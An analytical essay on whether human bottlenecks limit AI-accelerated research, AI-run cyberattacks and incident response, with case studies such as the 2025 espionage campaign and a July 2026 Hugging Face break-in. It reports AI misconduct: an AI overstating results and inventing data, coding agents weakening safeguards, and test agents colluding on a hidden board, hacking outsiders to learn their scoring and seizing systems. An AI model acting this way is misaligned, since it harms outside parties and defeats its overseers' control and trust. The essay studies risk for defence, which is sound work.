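NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. SlowCorp has the same chip time but far less labour, and AutomatedCorp is NormalCorp after automation, with AI researchers who do 50 years of thinking in one year. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The post's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so automation should speed up progress by a factor of at least about ten, and the author's best guess is twenty. Anyone who expects automation to make little difference has to explain why progress would depend so heavily on labour up to NormalCorp's level but not beyond it.

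This is a strong argument against treating chips as a hard limit without further evidence. The author also allows for crowding. If the exponent is 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, the fivefold increase in workforce in the first step gives about the same speedup (3.1 times) as the fiftyfold increase in the second (3.2 times).

Weak links are asymmetric, in that cutting an input lowers output much more than increasing it by the same factor raises output. In the weak-link formula with equal weights on labour and chips and an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a fiftieth reduces output to about 1/25, while multiplying labour by 50 does not even double it. If AI companies are now near the point where labour and chips are in balance, SlowCorp would do much worse than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp would do only a little better.

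The author doubts that researchers are near such a point. The computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-millionfold in twelve years, and it would be surprising if researchers had happened to reach the balance just now. One commenter answered that the scarce input might be the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, which has not grown nearly as much. If techniques that work on small models often fail on large ones, AutomatedCorp would still have to wait for large experiments despite its extra thinking. The author also asks readers to ignore any advantage from letting a single training run last for years, so the comparison leaves out part of what Trammell means by serial depth.

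Neither side has the measurement that would decide this. A version of the NanoGPT experiment could help if it held chip time constant and varied both the number of agents and how fast they thought.

### How far people limit automated research

While people still do some research tasks, there is a limit to what any amount of AI labour can add. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives it from a model in which research consists of many tasks that are weak links for one another:

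Maximum research capacity = L(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the human workforce, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which has to be below one. The formula assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 100 researchers divide their effort evenly over all tasks. At this elasticity, capacity is one divided by the average of 1/effort across tasks, so it equals 100. AI then takes over half the tasks and does them in unlimited amounts. The researchers move to the other half, where each task gets twice the effort, 200 instead of 100. The average of 1/effort is zero for the automated half and 1/200 for the researchers' half, which makes 1/400 overall. Capacity is therefore 400, or four times the workforce. If the researchers could not change tasks, capacity would be 200, as under Amdahl's law.

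With nine tenths of the tasks automated, the limit is 100 times the workforce. The table gives the limit for other elasticities, as a multiple of the workforce. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 when fitting the model to data.

| Elasticity | Half the tasks automated | Nine tenths automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 22 | 464 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
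| 0.61 | 5.9 | 367 | about 134,000 |

These are upper limits, and a company with limited chips may stay far below them. If the AI could do as much work as 1,000 researchers, then with nine tenths of the tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, capacity would be about 11 times the workforce, compared with the upper limit of 100 times. In that case, the shortage of chips would restrict research much more than the shortage of people.

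Adding capacity also speeds up research less than proportionally, because parallel work overlaps. At a parallelization exponent of 0.4, four times the capacity gives about 1.7 times the rate of progress, and 100 times the capacity gives 6.3 times.

Runaway progress is possible even if people keep doing some of the research, which is the most important result for the idea of a natural brake. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task. Progress can still accelerate without end, with the same chips and the same human workforce, if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough and AI's work per chip grows fast enough. This acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations run with a range of plausible values. In 80% of the simulations, growth in work per chip was a tighter limit than the rate at which the human share shrank.

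Tadepalli treats the 49% as a sign of how uncertain the question is. The model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore slow progress even where the model predicts an explosion.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) contains some of the most detailed published figures on how much research AI agents can already do alone. The subtitle refers to how unevenly the agents perform. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. The rates below count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

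| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

The gap between 79% and 25% shows how the slow steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose a researcher's week were split equally between the monitoring and the coding, an agent's success took none of the researcher's time, and every failure left the researcher with the whole task. The researcher would still have to do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the coding, or 48% of the original work. The week's work would go about twice as fast, and coding would take up more than three quarters of the remaining time. If agents were as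 good at the coding as at the monitoring, the work would go nearly five times as fast.

The percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they do not measure the automated share in Tadepalli's formula. Researchers may also have learned to choose better tasks, and OpenAI gives this warning about the rise from March to October.

Researchers now run many agents at once. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day in October, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

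OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once. People also still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and says computing power may also become a more important limit.

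Some bottlenecks have already disappeared. Agents became good enough at fixing problems with OpenAI's research software that one support team stopped holding office hours.

The overall effect on the pace of AI development is harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI help and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

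METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. But a doubling is far less than the speedups AI achieves on single tasks, as one would expect if slower steps still limited the whole process. METR did not find a bottleneck ahead, which is a reason not to count on those steps to limit the process for long.

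### Which harms have to wait for an experiment

Slow experiments give the most protection when someone has to build and test something dangerous before it works. People who want to cause harm still have to wait for cells to grow, but they can skip ethics review and peer review. In the fastest version of the biomedical example, an honest team that had to wait for both reviews would need 11.7 months, while a team that skipped them would need 3.6 months.

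Safety testing can delay the defence more than the attack. Covid-19 vaccine developers spent three months of their timetable spacing the doses and watching for side effects, and someone releasing a harmful organism would have no reason to do either. A forecast that counts every delay in legitimate research as protection will therefore be too optimistic.

A misaligned AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would also have to wait for training runs, and would need many chips that people control. This supports Liang's claim that new capabilities would take time. How much time is much less certain, because it depends on how many experiments the AI needs, and an AI with excellent judgement might need far fewer than people do.

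Restricting one line of research may also just move the work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments because early tests suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. OpenAI reports that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the restriction barely slowed its research as a whole.

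Flawed findings can spread without any new experiment. The researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed found it more plausible that AI could greatly speed up writing papers than that it could greatly speed up designing or running experiments. If they are right, the number of claims will grow faster than scientists' ability to test them. Peer review slows formal publication, but anyone can read and use a preprint during the wait, which averages 199 days. A doctor or another AI system could act on a false result long before a reviewer reads the paper.

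Research errors can be corrected sooner when others can easily check the work, as in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A faulty claim about a drug's side effects could stand for years, because checking it may require another trial.

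Some dangerous results need only computation, and for these the time that can't be shortened is close to zero. The AI system BioResearcher reportedly completed whole cycles of computer-based biology research in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people, because the research didn't require growing or measuring anything. In computer security, someone who finds a new way to break into a program can test it on their own machine within minutes.

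An AI agent inside a research company may not need to discover anything to cause harm. According to an October 2026 OpenAI incident report cited by EconoTimes, two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Weakening them required no training run or experiment, so the slow steps of AI research could not have delayed it.

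## Cyberattacks: from a few human approvals to none

Most cyberattacks use known methods, so the slow steps of research do little to delay them. The remaining human-paced steps are the attacker's work of choosing targets, deciding how far to go, checking what the AI has found, and turning the result into money or intelligence. Since September 2025, security researchers have documented attacks in which AI did most of this work, and some in which it apparently did everything up to the theft.

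### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

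The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and Anthropic estimates that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps 4 to 6 critical decisions per campaign. People decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Between these decisions, the AI worked for hours, at times making several requests a second, too fast for anyone to direct each one.

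In one of the two timed examples in Anthropic's report, Claude worked alone for 1 to 4 hours to find a way into a network, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take. The fan-out is the length of the whole cycle divided by the human time in it.

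| | AI time (minutes) | Human time (minutes) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in, least AI time and most review | 60 | 10 | 7 |
| Breaking in, midpoints | 150 | 6 | 26 |
| Breaking in, most AI time and least review | 240 | 2 | 121 |
| Extracting data, least AI time and most review | 120 | 20 | 7 |
| Extracting data, midpoints | 240 | 12.5 | about 20 |
| Extracting data, most AI time and least review | 360 | 5 | 73 |

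At the midpoints of the first example, the approval takes 6 of every 156 minutes, so one operator could run 26 intrusions at once. Removing the approval would shorten each cycle by only 4%.

The approvals also did little to limit the number of intrusions. If each intrusion needed five six-minute approvals, it would take half an hour of human time, and one operator could approve 16 intrusions in an eight-hour day. Approvals for all 30 targets would take 15 hours. The group may have attacked only 30 organisations because those were the ones it wanted to spy on.

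These figures are probably too high, because they assume that no agent waits for its operator and that the two examples are typical. If people's 10% to 20% share of the effort were also their share of the time, fan-out would be only 5 to 10. Anthropic does not define effort that way, but a fan-out that low is plausible, because the operators also had to choose targets, set up each campaign and persuade Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

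### Checking the AI's claims

The AI's unreliability slowed the group more than the approvals did. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

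If proper checking takes an hour per cycle instead of six minutes, fan-out falls from 26 to 3.5, and the operator completes one cycle an hour instead of ten. And if only one claim in five is true, each genuine result takes five hours of human time. Anthropic gives no figures for how long the checks took or how many claims were false, so the real effect could have been much smaller or larger.

This brake corresponds to the cost of checking in Liang's model, and it weakens when the AI becomes more accurate or software can do the checking. A program can test whether a login works by trying it, but judging whether a stolen document would interest an intelligence service is harder to automate. Attackers with simple, testable goals can therefore do without people sooner than spies can.

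An accurate AI still has to succeed at the attack itself. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who told an AI agent to find and attack targets on its own. The session the researchers recovered contained no human instructions after the initial task. The agent took minutes to choose targets, which Unit 42 estimates would have taken hundreds of hours by hand, but it did not break into any of them.

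The same hacker also attacked other targets by hand, stealing data from three organisations and taking control of software on 11 other systems. All the confirmed damage therefore came from the slow, human part of the operation. Unit 42 cautions that the agent failed narrowly, because its targets happened to have settings that blocked it, and that less careful organisations would have been exposed.

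### More than 100 companies in three weeks

Two months later, another hacker's agents did much better. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes how a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to do almost all the work of breaking into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the hacker's control panels open to anyone on the internet and watched the agents at work.

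Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters story, reports that the campaign began on 25 September 2026 with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each success and $4 for each attempt.

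One hundred break-ins of 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours. A person working at the agents' pace for 40 hours a week would need more than a year to do that much work. The campaign took three weeks because the agents worked around the clock and attacked many sites in parallel. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, about 55 attempts were under way at any time.

Forlini (2026) writes in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the campaign required no additional work from the hacker once the agents had started. That is probably close to the truth, though nobody outside the operation can be certain. Fagerland's own account, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), explains that Cairn, the software running the agents, lets an operator add hints while they work. He also links 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to the same cluster of activity, and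 thinks other software was supplying most of the tasks automatically.

Somebody still had to build that supply of tasks, choose the countries and type of business, and pay for the AI. But this work is nearly the same for 100 targets as for 10,000, so it hardly limits the number of targets, like the fixed serial work in Gustafson's programs. Adding a target to the campaign against online shops cost about $4, whereas adding one to the espionage campaign took a few more minutes of someone's attention.

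Once human attention is no longer scarce, other things limit the number of attacks. The money for AI eventually runs out, although at $4 an attempt, a million attempts would cost only about $4 million. Computing power can also be a limit. Unit 42 noticed that the hacker's agent had found 25,209 possible targets but sampled only about 100, probably to save computing power. Attacks are also limited by the number of sites with a weakness the agents can use, which may fall as owners fix their sites.

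The number of break-ins is also a poor measure of total damage. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere told Reuters that it had no sign of access to sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had reached a separate site that held only product support information. One hundred such break-ins could do less harm than one successful intrusion into a government agency.

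### Three claims to be first

Anthropic believed the 2025 espionage campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. At least two other companies have since announced their own firsts, each using a different definition.

*AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig announced in July 2026. An AI agent planned and carried out the attack with no person directing it. The agent stole login details, moved through the victim's systems, encrypted 1,342 configuration records in a database, and left a ransom note. When one login failed, it worked out why in 31 seconds. But it never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

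Google's case came in November. In September, its analysts had reported that attackers used several AI agents to collect thousands of login details in under six hours, and that the agents solved technical problems along the way without an operator (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). At that point, the analysts had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026).

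Two months later, attackers had carried out an intrusion with no human involved at any stage, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) describes the system, which the analysts named exploit_agent. It monitors security updates for widely used software, prepares attacks on the flaws they fix, and launches them. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Neither Otto nor Riley gives a number of victims.

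Anthropic's "first" allowed for a few human decisions. Sysdig's covered a single extortion attack, and Google's covered a system that looks for its own opportunities and can keep attacking indefinitely. The campaign against online shops falls between Sysdig's and Google's, because a person chose the kind of target but the agents found their own ways in.

Even in Google's case, someone had to install the system. Its configuration file contains a note in Russian on where to enter the keys for access to AI models. Mancini (2026) adds in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that Google puts the overall threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator takes part. So by Google's assessment, attacks without an operator were still unusual in November 2026.

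All these reports warrant some caution. Researchers usually infer that nobody was directing an attack because they find no human instructions in the logs or files they recover, but an operator could have used a channel that left no record there. Security companies also benefit from announcing something new. Still, several companies working separately found attacks with little or no human direction within a few months, so it is unlikely that all of them misread the evidence.

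These systems can also handle the unreliability that slowed the spies without a person's help. After the developers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. Testing them all would take a person days. An unattended system can run them all and keep whatever succeeds, so false claims take up computing time instead of human time.

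The drawback is that failed attempts leave traces. Riley reports that unrestricted agents leave so much evidence that they are easier to detect, at least for now. A spy who wants to stay hidden in a network for months therefore has a good reason to keep a person in charge of the riskier decisions, while someone trying 1,200 shops can tolerate being detected by many of them.

There are also signs that the overall pace of attacks is rising. In August 2026, Google counted 22 flaws that attackers had used before the software's makers knew about them. The monthly count had been 11 earlier in the year and had averaged eight in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI having removed some of the delay in preparing attacks, but the higher figure covers only one month, and the count doesn't measure how many attacks used these flaws or how many of the attackers relied on AI.

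### Why the cases are not a controlled comparison

Much else changed between these cases besides the number of human approvals, so the removal of approvals may not explain why the number of victims rose from a handful to more than 100.

| Case | Aim | Targets | Known result | Human work during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Intelligence | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions | A few approvals, plus checking results |
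| Agent found by Unit 42, 2026 | Any access it could get | Exposed systems in China | No break-ins | None found after the first instruction |
| Extortion attack found by Sysdig, 2026 | Ransom | A company database | 1,342 records encrypted, with no key | None found |
| Online shops, 2026 | Access to sell or use later | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies breached | Almost none |
| Attack system found by Google, 2026 | Not established | French websites, among others | Victims' data on the attackers' server | None found |

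The targets differed most. The spies wanted particular technology companies and government agencies, which usually have security teams. The other hacker wanted any shop with enough customers and could skip the difficult ones. Agents succeeded at about 8% of the shops (100 out of 1,200). The spies' success rate may have been higher, depending on how many intrusions "a handful" means, but we can't judge the value of human approvals by comparing the two rates because the targets were so different.

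AI models also improved during the year between the two campaigns. Forlini quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who says the tools had become meaningfully better at writing code and acting on their own. The espionage group might have dropped its approvals too if it had used the later models, or it might have kept them to avoid detection.

Investigators also had a different view of each attack. Anthropic saw what the spies did with Claude but not with other tools. Fagerland saw the hacker's instructions and the agents' progress, but had limited information about what happened to the victims afterwards. He also found only attackers who had left their control panels open, and saw no obvious government activity. State hackers may use similar systems and protect them better. We can therefore learn more from the known cases about careless criminals than about the most capable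 attackers.

The two halves of the operation described by Unit 42 are the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the same person ran both with access to similar tools. The human-led half did better, but the agent and the person attacked different software with different weaknesses, and luck could explain the result. A proper test would run the same agents against copies of the same network, with and without required approvals, and compare how many attacks succeeded, how long they took and how often defenders noticed.

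Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that a large campaign of successful break-ins doesn't require human approval, because at least one such campaign needed almost none. No one yet knows how much faster or more damaging an attack becomes without approvals, although Anthropic's times suggest that removing approvals that take only a few minutes speeds it up only slightly.

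### Turning access into money

Breaking in is only part of a crime for profit. The attackers in the shop campaign seemed to want lasting access to payment systems for what Snorre Fagerland calls "later monetization", so they had yet to earn anything from most of their work when he watched them.

A similar delay appears in a theft from payment companies. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that one operator set agents on 26 payment and affiliate companies between 17 and 25 November 2026, for about $3 per target. The security company SOCRadar found card numbers from three of the companies on the operator's server. Paganini's *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) also reports that some of the stolen records included the security codes that shops ask for. About 400,000 of the cards had not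 expired, but SOCRadar had not seen any of them offered for sale.

A thief who needed one minute to use each unexpired card would take more than three years of 40-hour weeks to use them all. In practice, criminals sell cards in bulk or use software to charge them, so the delay is shorter. But they still need buyers, or a way to spend the money before banks cancel the cards.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied this bottleneck in spam email by tracing the business from the message to the payment. They collected spam for three months and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, counterfeit goods and software on sale. Sellers could send another million messages for almost nothing and quickly replace a blocked web address, but replacing a bank took days or weeks of paperwork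 and checks.

Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, concluded in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that thieves faced a different shortage: they ran short of money mules before they ran short of passwords. A bank can usually reverse a transfer made with a stolen password, so the thief needs a mule to receive the money in their own account and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule owes the money.

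Suppose a gang can recruit 20 money mules a week, and each can pass on $5,000 before a bank closes the account. The gang can then steal at most $100,000 a week, even if AI agents collect ten times as many passwords. To steal more, it has to recruit more mules or persuade each one to move more money, and both take human effort and expose the gang to the police.

Criminals have more ways to be paid now than when this research was done. A company can pay a ransom in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. The criminal may still need help to turn a large sum into ordinary money, but does not need a mule for each victim. Claims Journal reports that one of the hackers Fagerland observed tried to make AI agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. If such an attack succeeded, breaking in and taking the money would be almost the same step.

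Some thefts from ordinary accounts also avoid the shortage of money mules, because an attacker who can spend a victim's balance directly may not need a mule to move the money. In October 2026, for example, an attacker used an AI agent against OpenCode, a coding platform. Forlini reports that the attack affected 1.4% of the platform's users and that the attacker spent their money, with some losing as much as $1,700.

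### Ransoms and secrets

Ransom negotiations are slow partly because the victim company needs time to find out what it has lost, consult lawyers and insurers, and decide whether to pay. An AI agent can write threatening messages at any hour, but the attacker cannot speed up these steps. However, 100 companies can go through them in the same week, so they delay each payment without limiting how many companies the attacker can extort.

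If criminals do the negotiating themselves, their time becomes a bottleneck. A negotiator who spends ten hours on each victim can deal with four in a 40-hour week, however many companies the agents break into. An AI could take over most of the negotiating. The evidence on unattended attacks covers breaking in, stealing data and encrypting it. There is much less evidence about AI agents that bargain with a victim and collect the payment.

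Spies also have work to do after the break-in. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its likely value and wrote summaries, which reduced how much people had to read. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. Those teams still had to watch the networks, and officials had to decide what to do with the information. A government that takes a month to act on a rival's stolen plans causes less harm than one that acts the next day.

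Stolen secrets can still cause harm after the delay, though. A product design can remain useful for years, and a list of informants can endanger people as soon as one official reads it. So slow human analysis limits the harm from a large volume of ordinary information much more than the harm from a few important files.

### Damage before the thief is paid

A payment bottleneck limits a criminal's income more than it limits victims' losses. Each break-in costs the victim money even if the thief never earns from it, because the company has to investigate, repair its systems and perhaps warn its customers. If a bank spends $5 to replace each stolen card, replacing 400,000 cards costs $2 million. By comparison, the AI used against all 26 companies cost about $78, at $3 a target.

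A simple formula separates the two parts of the damage. Let n be the number of break-ins in a week, b the damage done by each break-in itself, k the largest number that the thieves can turn into money, and c the extra damage when they do:

D = n × b + min(n, k) × c

Suppose a gang breaks into 10 companies a week and can profit from all of them, because k is also 10. Each break-in costs $5,000 to repair, and each theft that follows costs the victim another $50,000, so the total is $550,000 a week. If AI raises the number of break-ins tenfold to 100 but k stays at 10, the total rises to $1 million, which is less than double.

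This example uses invented numbers, but the brake works only if most of the damage comes after the break-in. If each attack instead destroyed $55,000 worth of data at once, 100 attacks would cost $5.5 million, ten times as much as before, and the shortage of mules or negotiators would not limit the damage.

The extortion attack found by Sysdig is close to that second case. Whoever launched it presumably wanted a ransom, but the agent left no key to recover the records, making the loss permanent before anyone could negotiate. No buyer, mule or negotiator had to act for the damage to occur. Victims have little reason to pay someone who cannot restore their data, so a criminal who depends on ransoms has a reason to correct this mistake and keep the damage reversible.

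Someone who wants only to destroy has no such reason. A hostile government might erase a rival's records during a conflict, or a misaligned AI might disable systems that stood in its way. AI agents have already broken into outside systems by accident during tests, with no plan to sell anything. A destructive attacker may need people only to set up the agents and give the order. Where a single success could disable a hospital or a power grid, even a slow and costly setup gives little protection.

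## How fast people notice and stop the damage

Human-paced steps also slow the people who have to stop an attack or an accident. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and the damage continues in the meantime. For a single event, the damage is roughly

damage = r × (t_n + t_d + t_s)

Here r is the damage done per hour, and the three times are the hours people take to notice, decide and stop. In the earlier damage formula, this product is L, the damage from a harmful item that the check misses.

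Suppose a faulty change costs the software team $1,000 an hour. Customers take 40 hours to report it, the manager takes 8 hours to decide to withdraw it, and a programmer takes 2 hours to do so. Over those 50 hours, the team loses $50,000. If AI agents start using the product and make ten times as many transactions an hour, the same 50 hours could cost $500,000. Amdahl's law applies to the response too. An AI monitor that noticed the fault at once would save 40 hours, but the other 10 would remain, so the damage would fall by a factor of five at most.

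Slower review before a release reduces the average damage per week, but a slower response afterward increases it. If the reviewer takes twice as long over each change and catches the same share of faults, harmful changes get out half as often. If the people who respond also take twice as long, each harmful change does twice as much damage, so the average damage per week is the same as before but comes in rarer, larger losses.

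The formula assumes a steady rate, but some damage speeds up. If the number of computers infected by a malicious program starts at one and doubles every hour, it reaches 32 in five hours and about 1,000 in ten. Other damage, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, is over before anyone can react.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to find the off switch

Two failures that did not involve AI show how much damage automated systems can do while people respond. The first was at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

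In late July 2012, Knight's staff installed new trading software on eight servers over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, old code on that server began sending stock orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

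Knight could have noticed the fault before it lost any money. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, its computers sent staff 97 emails identifying the error, and the market did not open until 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them.

Soon after trading opened, senior staff saw that one account was filling up with shares, but deciding what to do took much longer. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began sending faulty orders too.

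The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate those positions grew, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop could have halted the orders almost immediately after that, and Knight already had one for some strategies in another part of the firm.

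A federal rule already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. According to the order, a Knight trading desk had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

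### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

The second failure shows that damage can last long after people have stopped its cause. CrowdStrike sells software that watches customers' computers for attacks. It released a faulty update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the update at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes, the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 a minute.

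This release went out without a final human review. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that CrowdStrike relied on a program called a content validator to approve such updates, without testing how they behaved on working machines. CrowdStrike also relied on the results of earlier tests that people had done in March.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, which is quick by the usual standards of human response. If it had taken only five minutes, the update would still have crashed about 545,000 computers at the average pace. If CrowdStrike had instead sent the update to 1% of its customers first and still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 would have crashed. Limiting how fast damage can spread is especially useful when people can't react much faster.

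Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. Many crashed each time they started, so they could not reliably download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If half the machines had needed 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken more than a million hours of labor. But thousands of technicians could work in parallel, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) notes that customers and partners restored many systems within hours.

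CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows machines running the software were online by 29 July, ten days after the release. This figure includes machines that never crashed, so it overstates the share of broken machines that had been repaired. The damage from an outage like this one depends on the number of machines broken before the release is stopped, multiplied by how long each one stays broken.

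### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

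Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. The table combines METR's findings with OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw examples of both |
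| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security alert sounded, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Had overloaded a shared service the day before | OpenAI took the service offline and removed the agents' access |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 12 July | Became less active as many runs ended | METR could not establish why the runs ended |
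| 13 July | Copied private code | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A new alert sounded, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |

A faster alarm would not have been enough, because the first alert came two weeks before the break-in and the people who saw the activity judged that the test could go on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the internal team had seen the message board a month before that alert. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know the board existed or understand its importance. An organisation can fail to act on a danger that one team has noticed if the knowledge does not reach the people who can order a stop.

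The response on 19 July was quicker but still slower than the agents. The alert sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

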